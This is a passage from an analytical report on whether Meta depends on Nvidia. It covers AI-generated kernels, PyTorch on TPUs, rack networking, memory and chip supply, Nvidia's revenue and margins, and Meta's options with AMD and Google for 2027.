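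A missing kernel is a worse problem than a slow one. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare their data, such as sorting a person's age into a range. If the accelerator has no kernel for one of these, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers. In one MTIA model that worked this way, the slowest 1 per cent of requests took at least 97 milliseconds, close to Meta's limit of 100. Sending data between the servers accounted for 10 to 20 milliseconds of this.

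Meta's engineers estimate that writing and tuning a kernel for a new platform takes two to eight weeks. At that rate, 200 kernels would take one engineer between 8 and 31 years. Many of the 200 are simple, so the true figure is probably towards the low end, but Meta would have to repeat much of the work for the next chip. Meta has to pay for all of MTIA's kernels itself, while Nvidia's customers can share the cost because Nvidia and thousands of outside developers write kernels for its GPUs.

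### Meta's AI for writing kernels

Meta built KernelEvolve to automate this work. An engineer specifies an operation in ordinary PyTorch, along with the data sizes that matter in production. A language model then writes a kernel, usually in Triton. The system can use Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or Meta's own models.

KernelEvolve runs the new kernel on the target chip and compares the output with PyTorch's. A kernel that crashes or gives the wrong answer scores zero. A correct one normally scores PyTorch's running time divided by its own, so a kernel that is twice as fast scores 2. KernelEvolve saves every attempt, picks the most promising ones and prompts the language model to improve them. Each prompt includes measurements of where the last kernel lost time and any documentation that might help.

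The documentation is essential for MTIA because language models were trained on very little public text about Meta's chips. Without it, the models wrote GPU code that failed to compile on MTIA or gave wrong results. Meta's engineers assembled at least 100 documents on the three chip families for KernelEvolve to search. Other companies with unusual chips could do the same, but someone who understands the chip has to write the documents.

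KernelEvolve took 300 search steps to find its best convolution kernel for the H100. Early attempts scored about 2,000, which appears to mean 2,000 runs per second, or half a millisecond per run. That was slower than PyTorch's 0.34 milliseconds. The final version took 0.15 milliseconds. It used two kernels instead of five because it worked on the numbers in their original order.

Meta repeated the test on four other chips. It also compared the new kernels with a common workaround, which is to treat the sequence as an image one pixel high and use a two-dimensional convolution. Engineers do this because chip suppliers have put more effort into making two-dimensional convolutions fast.

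| Chip | Speed relative to PyTorch's standard version | Speed relative to the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77 times | 1.35 times |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30 times | 1.62 times |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 times | 1.25 times |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 times | 1.06 times |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54 times | 4.71 times |

These figures compare each chip with its own earlier software, so they don't show which chip is fastest. MTIA v3, probably the chip now called the MTIA 300, gained the most because its existing software was the least mature. KernelEvolve also sped up the H100, but MTIA's speed relative to the H100 still rose to about 2.9 times its earlier level on this operation. The small gain on the MI350 could mean that AMD's library was already good, or that KernelEvolve was worse at writing code for that chip.

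The convolution kernel is also highly specialised. On a much larger dataset that Meta had not optimised it for, it ran at half the speed of the workaround on the H100. When a generated kernel is slower, Meta switches back to the chip supplier's library, so it still needs cuDNN on Nvidia's GPUs. MTIA has no equally mature library to fall back on.

Meta tested 160 basic PyTorch operations on the H100, the MI350 and MTIA v3, and KernelEvolve produced a correct kernel in all 480 cases. Correct kernels were not always fast. In one example Meta's engineers describe, the kernel for simple addition improved during the search but reached only 70 per cent of PyTorch's speed. For MTIA, even a slow kernel can be valuable if it lets a model run on the chip at all.

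This is good evidence that AI is lowering the software barrier for Meta. KernelEvolve was already writing kernels for hundreds of production models, and Meta's engineers report that it takes hours to write kernels that took people weeks. Even at a day per kernel, 200 would take less than a working year. Meta has more than 1,500 advertising models in its ranking systems, and many of the small ones could now be worth moving to MTIA. Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 have much stronger successors, which should write better kernels.

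But most of KernelEvolve's published results are for recommendation models, which Meta was already moving to its own chips. The results also include a few operations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and one of those kernels was 4.6 times as fast as PyTorch's version. Besides fast kernels, training a large language model requires software that coordinates tens of thousands of chips and recovers when one fails. An automatic tool can check a single kernel in seconds, but many faults in a large cluster appear only after it has run for days. Meta's experience with Nvidia's GPUs is still a strong reason to keep using them for training large language models.

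### PyTorch on Google's TPUs

Google has tried to make moving to TPUs easier by supporting PyTorch directly through new software called TorchTPU. Chang and Hsiao's *Google reportedly launches TorchTPU project to boost TPU compatibility with PyTorch* cites a Reuters report that the project was meant to challenge CUDA's dominance. Developers could already run PyTorch on TPUs through an older tool, but TechInformed, citing Reuters, says many teams still had to do significant extra engineering. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page describes TorchTPU as "built with Meta".

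*TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) explains how the convolution is handled differently on a TPU. PyTorch first records the model's operations as a graph, which TorchTPU translates into StableHLO, a standard way of describing calculations on tables of numbers. Google's XLA compiler then produces the TPU's instructions, planning the calculation and the transfers between chips together so that the chips can compute while data is still moving.

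PyTorch can also run operations one at a time, as developers often do when looking for mistakes. This is slow on a TPU because a single small operation gives the chip too little work. TorchTPU can group operations as they arrive, and Google's engineers found that this made programs 50 to more than 100 per cent faster.

TorchTPU doesn't use Triton, and custom kernels remain specific to TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. Meta's 8,000 Triton kernels give it some freedom to move among Nvidia, AMD and MTIA, but they are little help in moving to TPUs. If a model depends on one, Meta has to rewrite the kernel in Pallas or JAX, or let XLA generate code from the standard PyTorch version and accept whatever speed it gets. In April, Google's engineers were working on support for Helion, another kernel language that Meta uses, but Meta has fewer than 600 kernels in all of its newer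 languages combined.

Some models may also need a different design to run efficiently on TPUs. A transformer divides part of its work among "attention heads", which often handle 64 numbers each, but current TPUs are most efficient with 128 or 256. Developers choose this size before training, so Meta could run an existing model with the smaller heads and waste some of the TPU's capacity, or use larger heads in the next model it trains. XLA may also have to recompile the program when the length of the text changes, which is inconvenient for chatbots because their conversations keep growing. Google was trying to fix this in 2026.

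Google wants developers to eventually be able to move a simple program to TPUs by changing only the word "cuda" to "tpu", according to *TorchTPU* (2026), its slides for a PyTorch conference in Paris. Progress has been quick. By October, Meta was running AI in production on TPUs with SGLang, and SemiAnalysis expects TorchTPU to help SGLang and similar programs support new models sooner by letting them reuse their existing PyTorch code.

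Meta has shown that it can run recommendation models on MTIA and some inference on TPUs without CUDA. Software alone is now a fairly weak reason for it to buy Nvidia's GPUs for those jobs. Most companies have neither Meta's engineers nor its control over the code, so moving off CUDA is still much harder for them.

### NVLink inside the rack

GPUs that share a job need to exchange data quickly, and NVLink is Nvidia's private network for this. In a Blackwell rack, each of the 72 GPUs has 18 NVLink connections, one to each of 18 switch chips, so data can get from any GPU to any other through a single switch. A GPU can also read another's memory directly. A GPU's 18 connections together carry 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, about nine times as much as the network card that links it to other racks.

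This difference matters most when Meta splits a model across several GPUs, which must then combine their results at every layer. With NVLink, Meta can treat a rack almost as one large accelerator.

Meta can't put an AMD GPU or an MTIA chip in an empty slot in one of these racks; it has to replace the whole rack. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, sees this as a change in how customers choose, because network speed, memory, power and cooling now matter alongside GPU speed. Nvidia benefits because each rack also includes its CPUs and switches. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), finance chief Colette Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue at about $40 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin, up from $25 billion for Blackwell. The higher figure assumes that the customer also buys Nvidia's networking and other equipment.

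Nvidia is no longer the only company with this kind of system. AMD's Helios and the planned MTIA 400 systems also join 72 chips, and Google can connect thousands of TPUs in one pod. TPUs are connected differently. Each chip has direct links to its neighbours, and data for a distant chip passes through others on the way. This design scales to very large systems, but the software has to place the work so that most data travels only a short distance.

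Nvidia still has a head start. Meta has trained its Muse models on Nvidia's racks, while AMD's customers received their first Helios racks only in the second half of 2026. If Helios proves reliable at scale, NVLink will be more a good product feature than an obstacle to leaving Nvidia. Meta will still have to keep most large jobs within one supplier's equipment. It can't easily join 36 Nvidia GPUs and 36 AMD GPUs into a fast group for one model, so spare capacity on one supplier's equipment may be no use to a job running on the other's.

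### Spectrum-X between racks

Meta connects its racks over a slower network that uses Ethernet, the standard technology in data centres. Ordinary Ethernet usually sends each stream of data along a single path, which spreads traffic fairly evenly when there are thousands of small streams. AI training produces a few very large streams at once, so two of them may share one cable while the next cable is idle. All the GPUs then wait for the slowest transfer.

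Nvidia's Spectrum-X combines Ethernet switches with special network cards. The switches spread the pieces of a data stream over whichever paths are least busy, and the receiving card puts them back in order. The equipment also measures congestion and slows the senders before queues build up. NVIDIA (2025) claims that a very large AI supercomputer reached 95 per cent of the network's theoretical throughput with Spectrum-X, compared with about 60 per cent for off-the-shelf Ethernet at scale. A transfer that needs 60 milliseconds on a perfect network would take about 63 milliseconds at 95 per cent throughput and 100 milliseconds at 60 per cent.

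Meta probably gains less than that, because its engineers have designed and tuned their own data-centre networks for years. Nvidia chose an easy comparison, and a more useful one for Meta would be with the best switches it could build using Broadcom's chips, which can spread traffic in similar ways.

Meta has also limited its dependence on Nvidia in networking. It puts Nvidia's switch chips into Minipack3N, a switch that runs Meta's own software, FBOSS. FBOSS configures and monitors the switches and controls where they send traffic. Meta's other network tools work through FBOSS, and engineers need to write only a relatively small layer of code for each kind of switch chip. Meta can therefore use Nvidia's and Broadcom's chips in the same network, and it can fix a fault or add a feature in FBOSS without waiting for Nvidia.

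Of everything Nvidia sells to Meta, the network between racks is probably among the easiest parts to replace, along with standalone CPUs. Ethernet connects equipment from any supplier, and Meta can already manage another company's switches with its FBOSS software. But Spectrum-X gets part of its performance from Nvidia's network cards, so replacing only the switches might lose some of the benefit. Meta also can't use FBOSS to open NVLink to other suppliers' equipment.

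### The shared shortage of chips and memory

Better software and open networks help Meta only if another supplier has chips to sell. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Meta all rely on TSMC to make their most advanced processors. According to Nvidia, Vera Rubin uses TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes and its CoWoS packaging. The processor can't be used until a factory packages it with its memory. CoWoS does this by placing the processor and stacks of HBM side by side on a thin layer of wiring, which is fine enough to carry terabytes of data a second between them.

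The companies don't compete for exactly the same production lines. Broadcom is designing new MTIA chips for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and AMD uses that process for the main computing parts of the MI450. A shortage of 3-nanometre capacity could therefore delay Nvidia's Rubin without delaying the new MTIA chips or the MI450. But Broadcom and AMD, two of Meta's main alternatives to Nvidia, may compete with each other for 2-nanometre capacity.

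Nvidia's GPUs and the alternatives all need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which only Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make in large quantities. Buying from AMD could increase the amount Meta needs, because an MI450 has 432 gigabytes of HBM and a Rubin GPU has 288. At roughly 300,000 GPUs per gigawatt, a gigawatt of MI450s uses 130 million gigabytes, 50% more than the 86 million in a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs. Meta would get more memory for its models, but the three manufacturers would have to produce it.

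The kind of phone memory used in the MTIA 200 is too slow for large language models. Using it may not avoid the shortage either, because the same companies make most of the world's ordinary memory and can move factory space to whichever kind is more profitable.

In August, Kress told analysts that memory prices were "extreme" and would rise further in 2027. She expected supply to be a bottleneck until at least January 2028, the end of Nvidia's 2028 financial year. Customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's business would double in that financial year, but the company expected to grow by only about 70 per cent, enough to meet around 85 per cent of demand. In November it raised its growth forecast to roughly 75 per cent, according to Kerravala. The real gap between supply and demand may be smaller, because buyers who expect a shortage often ask for more than they need.

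### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia has responded to the shortage by reserving parts years ahead. In August it reported $279 billion of supply commitments. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*, a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap, attributes them mainly to long-term contracts with the three memory makers. By November the total had risen to $390 billion. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, gives a figure of $540 billion, which also includes Nvidia's commitments to customers.

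Nvidia's production costs were about $29 billion in the quarter to October, judging by the revenue and gross margin that Blackwood reports. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of production, or about 20 months if costs doubled as Nvidia grew. But the contracts don't all fall due that soon. Kress, who also became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned in November, said that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

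Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that this buying "effectively denies its rivals access to sufficient production capacity". This is probably partly true, since a factory can't sell the same capacity twice. But "denies" is too strong, because rivals can still get chips, though perhaps fewer than they could sell. AMD has started large-scale shipments and reportedly plans about three gigawatts for 2027, and Google has enough TPUs to offer Meta hundreds of megawatts.

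Nvidia's orders also pay for factories that might not otherwise exist. Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, makes substrates, the small circuit boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the server. Under a new agreement, it plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. AMD can't use that capacity, but Nvidia may need less from other suppliers. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus doesn't expect to have all the extra capacity until the third quarter of 2028, so even Nvidia's orders can't end a shortage quickly.

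Tom's Hardware also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia's supply commitments rose by almost $250 billion in a single quarter. This doesn't fit the totals, which rose by less than half that amount between August and November. If the increase came earlier, Nvidia would have had only about $30 billion of commitments before it. SemiAnalysis may have included other kinds of guarantee.

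### Meta's own contracts for parts

Meta has started to reserve components too, through multiyear contracts with Samsung, Sandisk and Sumitomo Electric. InternetUA's *Meta запустить виробництво власного ШІ-чипа, щоб зменшити залежність від Nvidia* (2026), an account of the July Reuters story, doesn't give the contracts' values or quantities, but reports that the shortage of memory chips had already led Apple to raise its prices.

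Meta's contracts for Sandisk's flash storage and Sumitomo's optical fibre are useful whichever accelerator it installs, because every large cluster has to store training data and connect its racks. The Samsung contract may cover HBM for MTIA, ordinary memory for servers, or both. It probably doesn't help Meta get more GPUs, since Nvidia and AMD buy the HBM for their own GPUs. If the contract includes HBM, it removes one of the main risks to Meta's plan to install a gigawatt of its own chips by September 2027, but Meta would still depend on Broadcom and TSMC for the rest.

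Meta gains from having several suppliers even though they share the same factories. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom each have their own arrangements with TSMC and the memory makers. By ordering from all of them, Meta can get part of each company's allocation, while a customer that used only Nvidia would have to wait for Nvidia's. Meta also has some protection if one design is late or one production line has problems. Using several suppliers increases Meta's share of the supply, mostly by leaving less for other buyers. It doesn't increase the total supply much unless someone builds more factories in response to the orders.

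For Meta in late 2026, supply is therefore the strongest of Nvidia's defences. A company that can run a model on four kinds of chip still has to buy Nvidia's if the other three have sold out. But Nvidia's supply commitments could become a weakness if demand for AI fell, because it would still have to pay for much of the memory it had reserved and would need customers to take it. Before he left, even Huang had apparently begun to doubt that this way of buying could last, according to Tom's Hardware. Meta has put off choosing many of its servers for 2028 and later, so it could be in a good position to bargain.

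## Nvidia's hold on its largest customers

Nvidia has a hold on a customer if it can raise its prices or deliver late and still keep the order. Nvidia and its large customers keep their prices secret, so outsiders can't test this directly. They can look at how much of a customer's accelerator spending goes to Nvidia, how much profit Nvidia makes, how long the customer has committed to buying, and how much computing the customer could move to other chips within a year or two. The shortage makes all of these harder to interpret, because a company selling scarce goods can charge high prices even to customers who would like to leave.

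### Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion. Of that, $60.1 billion reportedly came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other customers, whose purchases rose by 195 per cent.

According to Moomoo's transcript of Nvidia's May earnings call, the company's hyperscale group consists of the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, so it includes Meta. The other group covers specialist AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses.

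If the other customers' purchases grew by 195 per cent, they came to $16.1 billion a year earlier. Hyperscalers accounted for the remaining $35.1 billion of that quarter's $51.2 billion in data-centre revenue. Hyperscale revenue therefore grew by 71 per cent, while its share of data-centre revenue fell from 69 to 56 per cent.

The 71 per cent growth rate is probably fairer than the 98 per cent implied by a table Nvidia published in May. That table has only $30.3 billion of hyperscale revenue for the year-ago quarter, which would also put the hyperscalers' starting share at 59 per cent. Nvidia seems to have moved some customers into the hyperscale group after May. In August, it reported hyperscale revenue of $49 billion, up 13 per cent on the previous quarter. That implies about $43 billion for the previous quarter, but the May table has $37.9 billion. The difference is also about $5 billion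 for the year-ago quarter.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | Other data-centre customers | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, May table | $30.3 billion | $20.9 billion | 59% |
| October 2025, implied by later growth rate | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% |
| April 2026, May table | $37.9 billion | $37.4 billion | 50% |
| April 2026, implied by later growth rate | About $43 billion | About $32 billion | 58% |
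| July 2026 | $49.0 billion | $40.0 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

The change in definition may have affected press coverage too. *Chart* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes, reported that hyperscale revenue had doubled in the July quarter but was still the slower-growing half of the business. The $49 billion is about twice the year-ago figure in the May table, but the earlier figure may leave out customers that Nvidia now counts as hyperscalers.

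Nvidia has become less reliant on hyperscalers, but most of the change happened before the end of April 2026. In the October quarter, sales to hyperscalers grew 23 per cent from the previous quarter, and sales to other customers grew 19 per cent. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, reported that about half of the data center business came from customers other than hyperscalers. That share was 45 per cent in the August figures.

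The split also understates how much hyperscalers use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia counts a GPU that Meta buys as a hyperscale sale, but puts it in the other group if CoreWeave buys it and rents it to Meta. At most $30 billion of Meta's known contracts with CoreWeave and Nebius goes to Nvidia. If those providers bought the equipment over two years, they would spend up to $3.75 billion a quarter on Meta's behalf. Moving that amount into the hyperscale group would raise its share from 56 to 59 per cent, and including other hyperscalers' rentals from specialist clouds would raise it further.

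Nvidia told analysts in August that the five biggest hyperscalers were expected to spend nearly $800 billion on capital projects in 2026. Its hyperscale revenue from February to October was about $152 billion, or a quarter of nine months' spending at that rate. If chips make up 60 per cent of the cost, as Bank of America assumes for Meta, Nvidia receives about two-fifths of what hyperscalers spend on chips. This estimate is rough because Nvidia's hyperscale group may include more than five companies and its revenue includes networking equipment. The remaining three-fifths pays for CPUs and memory as well as competing accelerators, so Nvidia's share of accelerator spending must be higher.

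### Profit margins and the cost of memory

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8 per cent in the October quarter. It had risen by 1.4 percentage points in a year, even though AMD, Google and the hyperscalers' own chip teams were offering alternatives.

Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter and a gross margin of 71 to 72 per cent, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Allowing for an extra week in that quarter, weekly revenue would grow by only 4 per cent and weekly production costs by 18 per cent, so gross profit per week would be flat. Nvidia may do better than this. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that its revenue for the October quarter was well above the $109.1 billion analysts had predicted.

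The most likely cause of the lower margin is the price of parts, especially memory. Finance chief Colette Kress had warned in August that memory prices were extreme and still rising, and Shilov reports that higher costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the financial year that starts in early 2027. The switch to Vera Rubin may also contribute, because a complete rack contains memory and networking parts on which Nvidia may earn less than on its processors. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) calls the pressure on margins temporary.

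A fall in Nvidia's margin would be evidence of a weakening hold if customers had negotiated lower prices, but not if memory had become more expensive and Nvidia could pass the cost on. The revised prices, presumably higher, will be a useful test. If hyperscalers pay them in 2027 and the margin recovers, it will be hard to argue that competition is restraining Nvidia. But AMD and Google also have to pay more for memory, so Nvidia could raise its price without becoming less competitive.

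Jensen Huang's resignation was announced on 12 November 2026, leaving Kress as interim chief executive. Nvidia also reportedly faces an inquiry by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but it raised its growth forecast on 17 November.

### How much Nvidia depends on Meta

Nvidia also depends on its largest customers, though by share of revenue it has become less dependent on any single buyer. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, one direct customer accounted for 16 per cent of revenue, or about $15 billion, according to Hudson Labs. A year earlier, two direct customers had accounted for 23 and 16 per cent.

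Nvidia's direct customers are not always the companies that use its chips. Nvidia's *Segment Information* lists distributors, server makers and cloud companies among them. If Meta buys servers from a manufacturer that bought the GPUs from Nvidia, the manufacturer is the direct customer and Meta is an indirect one. Hudson Labs notes that some indirect customers each account for at least 10 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but does not name them.

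Direct purchases also vary from quarter to quarter. Hudson Labs lists three direct customers at 16, 15 and 13 per cent of revenue for the first half of the year, but only one passed the 10 per cent disclosure threshold in the second quarter. The other two must have each bought at least $13 billion in the first quarter and less than $10 billion in the second. A server maker's large deliveries could explain this more easily than a sudden drop in a hyperscaler's demand.

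Meta's importance to Nvidia can be estimated from its capital expenditure, which was $34.9 billion from July to September. If 60 per cent of that went on chips and Nvidia supplied all of them, Meta spent about $21 billion with Nvidia, or 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its October quarter. If Meta spent the same share with Nvidia as hyperscalers do on average, the figure was about $9 billion, or 8 per cent. The true figure is probably in between, because Meta has no equivalent of Google's TPUs for its largest models.

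Nvidia could apparently replace even the higher amount. In August it expected to meet about 85 per cent of demand in its 2028 financial year, so its unmet orders would equal nearly 18 per cent of its sales. Buyers may have exaggerated those orders, and losing Meta would damage Nvidia's reputation as well as its revenue. Still, threatening to leave gives Meta little leverage while other customers are waiting for the same chips.

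### How Google, Amazon and Microsoft compare

None of the four largest hyperscalers publishes what share of its computing runs on its own accelerators, but their chips are at very different stages.

| Company | Own accelerator | Main work | Outside users | Recent plans for Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Training and inference | Rents and sells TPUs | Rents out Vera Rubin systems |
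| Amazon | Trainium | Training and inference | Supplies cloud customers | 2 million more by July 2028 |
| Microsoft | Maia | Mainly inference | In reported talks with Anthropic | Runs Vera Rubin in its cloud |
| Meta | MTIA | Recommendation, with language-model inference to follow | None | "Millions", with no end date |

Of Nvidia's largest customers, Google relies on it least for its own work, because it trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Google depends on Nvidia largely because of its cloud customers' software, which it can't rewrite for them.

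Amazon is in a similar position, although Trainium has fewer users. In August, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud would deploy another 2 million GPUs over the following two years. Even at Blackwell rack prices, they would cost close to $100 billion. So a company can develop its own accelerator, find customers for it and still order about as many Nvidia GPUs as the minimum implied by Meta's "millions". Nvidia also gave a specific quantity and an end date for Amazon's deployment, but not for Meta's.

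Microsoft's Maia programme is more like Meta's. Microsoft introduced the Maia 200 for inference in January 2026 and expected it to generate tokens at 30 per cent better performance per dollar, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. IEEE ComSoc also gives the chip's computing rate as over 10 petaflops at 4 bits, close to the 12 of Meta's MTIA 400. Microsoft planned to use the Maia 200 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its own office assistant, among other products. Analysts cited by IEEE ComSoc consider Amazon further ahead in selling its chips' capacity to others.

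Meta could in principle stop using Nvidia's chips sooner than Amazon or Microsoft because it has almost no cloud customers. Amazon and Microsoft might have excellent chips of their own and still need Nvidia's for customers such as a bank or a start-up with years of CUDA code. But so far Meta's own chips have done less of the work they would need to take over from Nvidia's.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest independent AI developers, are also spreading their purchases across suppliers. OpenAI is designing inference chips with Broadcom. It expected to deploy the first in the second half of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc. Anthropic has bought TPU systems from Google and was reportedly in talks to rent Microsoft's Maia chips. Yet Nvidia says it has expanded Anthropic's access to Blackwell and Rubin GPUs through cloud providers and is working with Anthropic on future designs.

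Nvidia is also trying to earn money from customers who stop buying its GPUs. Its NVLink Fusion programme lets other companies connect custom accelerators to Nvidia's rack equipment, and the chip designer MediaTek has agreed to offer it. A hyperscaler could then use custom accelerators in place of Nvidia's GPUs and still use Nvidia's networking equipment.

### What Google and Amazon sell to others

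Thomas Kurian, Google's cloud chief, said at a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026 that Google earns money from TPUs in three ways. It rents them out in its own cloud, sells complete systems to customers such as Anthropic for their own data centres, and sells through its joint venture with Blackstone. Kurian also said Google's accelerator business was more than twice the size of the next-largest hyperscaler's.

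That hyperscaler is presumably Amazon, so by Kurian's account Trainium earns less than half as much from outside customers as TPUs do. Kurian gave no dollar figure for either and had an obvious interest in favoring TPUs. It is also unclear what he counted, because a cloud company can rent out a chip directly or use it to run a paid AI service.

In a forecast quoted by IEEE ComSoc, Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak expects Google to sell only 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs outright in the second half of 2026, then 3.2 gigawatts for $84 billion in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts for $108 billion in 2028. His figure of $27 billion "selling at a 30% gross margin" must be the price per gigawatt, since $84 billion divided by 3.2 is about $26 billion.

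If Nowak is right, Google will be a serious competitor but still a much smaller one. Nvidia's revenue should be about $424 billion in its 2027 financial year, which ends in January 2027, and the company expects to grow by about 75 per cent the following year. That would bring its revenue to roughly $740 billion, almost nine times Google's TPU sales.

The expected margins are even further apart. Kress puts Nvidia's potential revenue at about $40 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment.

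| Per gigawatt | Nvidia Vera Rubin | TPU systems, Nowak's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40 billion | $27 billion |
| Gross margin | About 75% | 30% |
| Gross profit | $30 billion | $8 billion |
| Implied production cost | $10 billion | $19 billion |

The two columns don't cover identical equipment. Google's cost includes Broadcom's profit on the TPU's design, and probably parts and assembly that an Nvidia customer would pay a server maker for. A gigawatt of one chip may also do more work than a gigawatt of the other. But Nvidia evidently has a lot of room to cut its prices. If it charged $27 billion for the same equipment, its gross margin would still be 63 per cent, or about 60 per cent at the higher costs it expects in the coming quarter. Nvidia could therefore keep most of its customers even if it lost much of its pricing power.

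### How much Meta could move by the end of 2027

Meta reportedly plans to add seven gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027. It has committed to one gigawatt of its own chips and one of AMD's, and it is close to renting 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI. If all these chips arrived by the end of 2027, they would supply about a third of the increase. That share could change with a new Google Cloud TPU contract, which could raise it, or late deliveries, which could lower it.

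Most of the rest would probably have to come from Nvidia, because the alternatives are also scarce. An analyst estimated AMD's planned deployments for 2027 at about three gigawatts across all its customers, and Nowak expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPUs. Even if Meta could buy all of those chips and add a gigawatt of its own MTIA chips, it would have 7.2 gigawatts, barely enough for its planned expansion. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have already reserved much of the AMD and Google supply.

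By this measure, Nvidia's hold on Meta is strong for 2027, but it comes as much from Nvidia's access to production capacity as from Meta's technical needs. It could weaken quickly if AMD, Google or Meta obtained more chips from TSMC. Meta would keep using its existing Nvidia racks for years, but it could choose other chips for each new site.

### The case that Meta depends on Nvidia

One view is that Meta signed the February agreement because it had no realistic alternative. Meta trained its Muse models on Nvidia's GPUs. The week it announced the agreement, it cancelled Olympus, the chip meant to replace those GPUs, and Olympus's simpler replacement won't be ready for years. Meta also agreed to use more of Nvidia's CPUs and network equipment, which makes it harder to leave Nvidia later. AMD had to offer Meta shares then worth up to $31 billion, whereas Nvidia announced no such incentive.

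Meta's plans since then fit this view. Nvidia said in its October results that Meta intended to expand its use of Vera Rubin, Vera CPUs, Spectrum-X and BlueField-4, a processor that handles a server's networking and storage. Staying with Nvidia may also be getting easier. According to Kerravala, hyperscalers needed only about a month to get Vera Rubin systems into production, compared with roughly two months for Grace Blackwell. A customer that can install Nvidia's next system that quickly has less reason to spend months adapting its software to another supplier's.

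If Meta depends on Nvidia across its business, Nvidia should be able to raise prices without losing much of Meta's work, and Meta should keep buying mostly from Nvidia even when other chips are plentiful. Nvidia's 75 per cent margin is consistent with the first prediction. The second cannot be tested before about 2028 because of the shortage.

However, there is already good evidence against the broadest version of this claim. Meta runs recommendation models on hundreds of thousands of its own chips, uses TPUs for some inference, and could get a third of its new capacity in 2027 from other suppliers. A dependent customer might sign small contracts as insurance, but a gigawatt of chips costs well over $10 billion, which is a lot to spend for that purpose.

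Meta depends on Nvidia much more for training large language models than for inference. It has no publicly known alternative in use for training, and even one badly delayed model could cost it more than it would save on cheaper chips. But many of the GPUs it ordered will run inference, where it has other choices. Meta doesn't publish how it divides its computing between the two, so it is impossible to say how much of the Nvidia order is for each.

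### The case that Meta is bargaining

Meta may also have made the agreement to get its suppliers to compete. Within a month of the Nvidia announcement, Meta had also turned to AMD, Google and its own chip designers, showing every supplier that it had alternatives. A large public order for Nvidia would have helped, since AMD and Google knew they had to offer something better to win the next one.

Meta got very favorable terms from AMD, including a warrant that at signing was worth up to half the reported value of the purchases. Meta also seems to have left itself free to choose many of its servers for 2028 and later, as a buyer would if it expected better offers.

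If this plan were working on Nvidia, Nvidia should be making concessions. Lower prices for Meta alone would be almost impossible for outsiders to detect in Nvidia's accounts. If Meta had negotiated a 10 per cent discount on what would have been $15 billion of purchases in the October quarter, Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8 per cent would have been about 75.1 per cent without the discount.

A discount for all hyperscalers would be easier to see. If Nvidia had cut hyperscalers' prices by 10 per cent in the October quarter, its gross margin would have been 73.4 per cent, the same as a year earlier, instead of 74.8 per cent. Hyperscalers as a group therefore don't seem to have won large price cuts during the year, unless Nvidia's costs fell enough to hide them, which is unlikely given the price of memory.

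Large customers have won more time to pay. Nvidia's customers owed it $63.1 billion at the end of July 2026, up from $38.5 billion six months earlier. Hudson Labs attributes the increase to longer payment terms on large agreements with some financially strong customers. The amount owed rose from about 51 days of sales to about 60. Meta may be one of those customers, and its negative free cash flow would give it good reason to ask for longer terms.

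This concession is modest, because financing nine more days of sales, or about $9.5 billion, at 5 per cent interest would cost Nvidia less than $500 million a year. Nvidia's agreement in October to buy $3 billion of Meta's shares also helped Meta raise money, but unlike AMD's warrant it didn't make the chips cheaper, because Nvidia was paying for an asset it can sell again.

Bargaining therefore explains Meta's deal with AMD much better than its deal with Nvidia. AMD badly wanted a very large order from a famous customer, while Nvidia already had such orders and more demand than it could meet. Meta's bargaining position should improve if the shortage ends while AMD's racks and the MTIA 450 are working well. The best evidence of that improvement would be a Nvidia margin that kept falling after memory became cheaper.

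### The case that Meta is buying whatever it can get

Meta may have needed more chips than any one company could deliver. Its executives have said it wants as much computing as it can get in 2026 and 2027. A company in that position would order from Nvidia, AMD and Google at once, build its own chips, and rent capacity from any company with a powered data center. It wouldn't need a strong preference among suppliers or a plan to use one to bargain with another.

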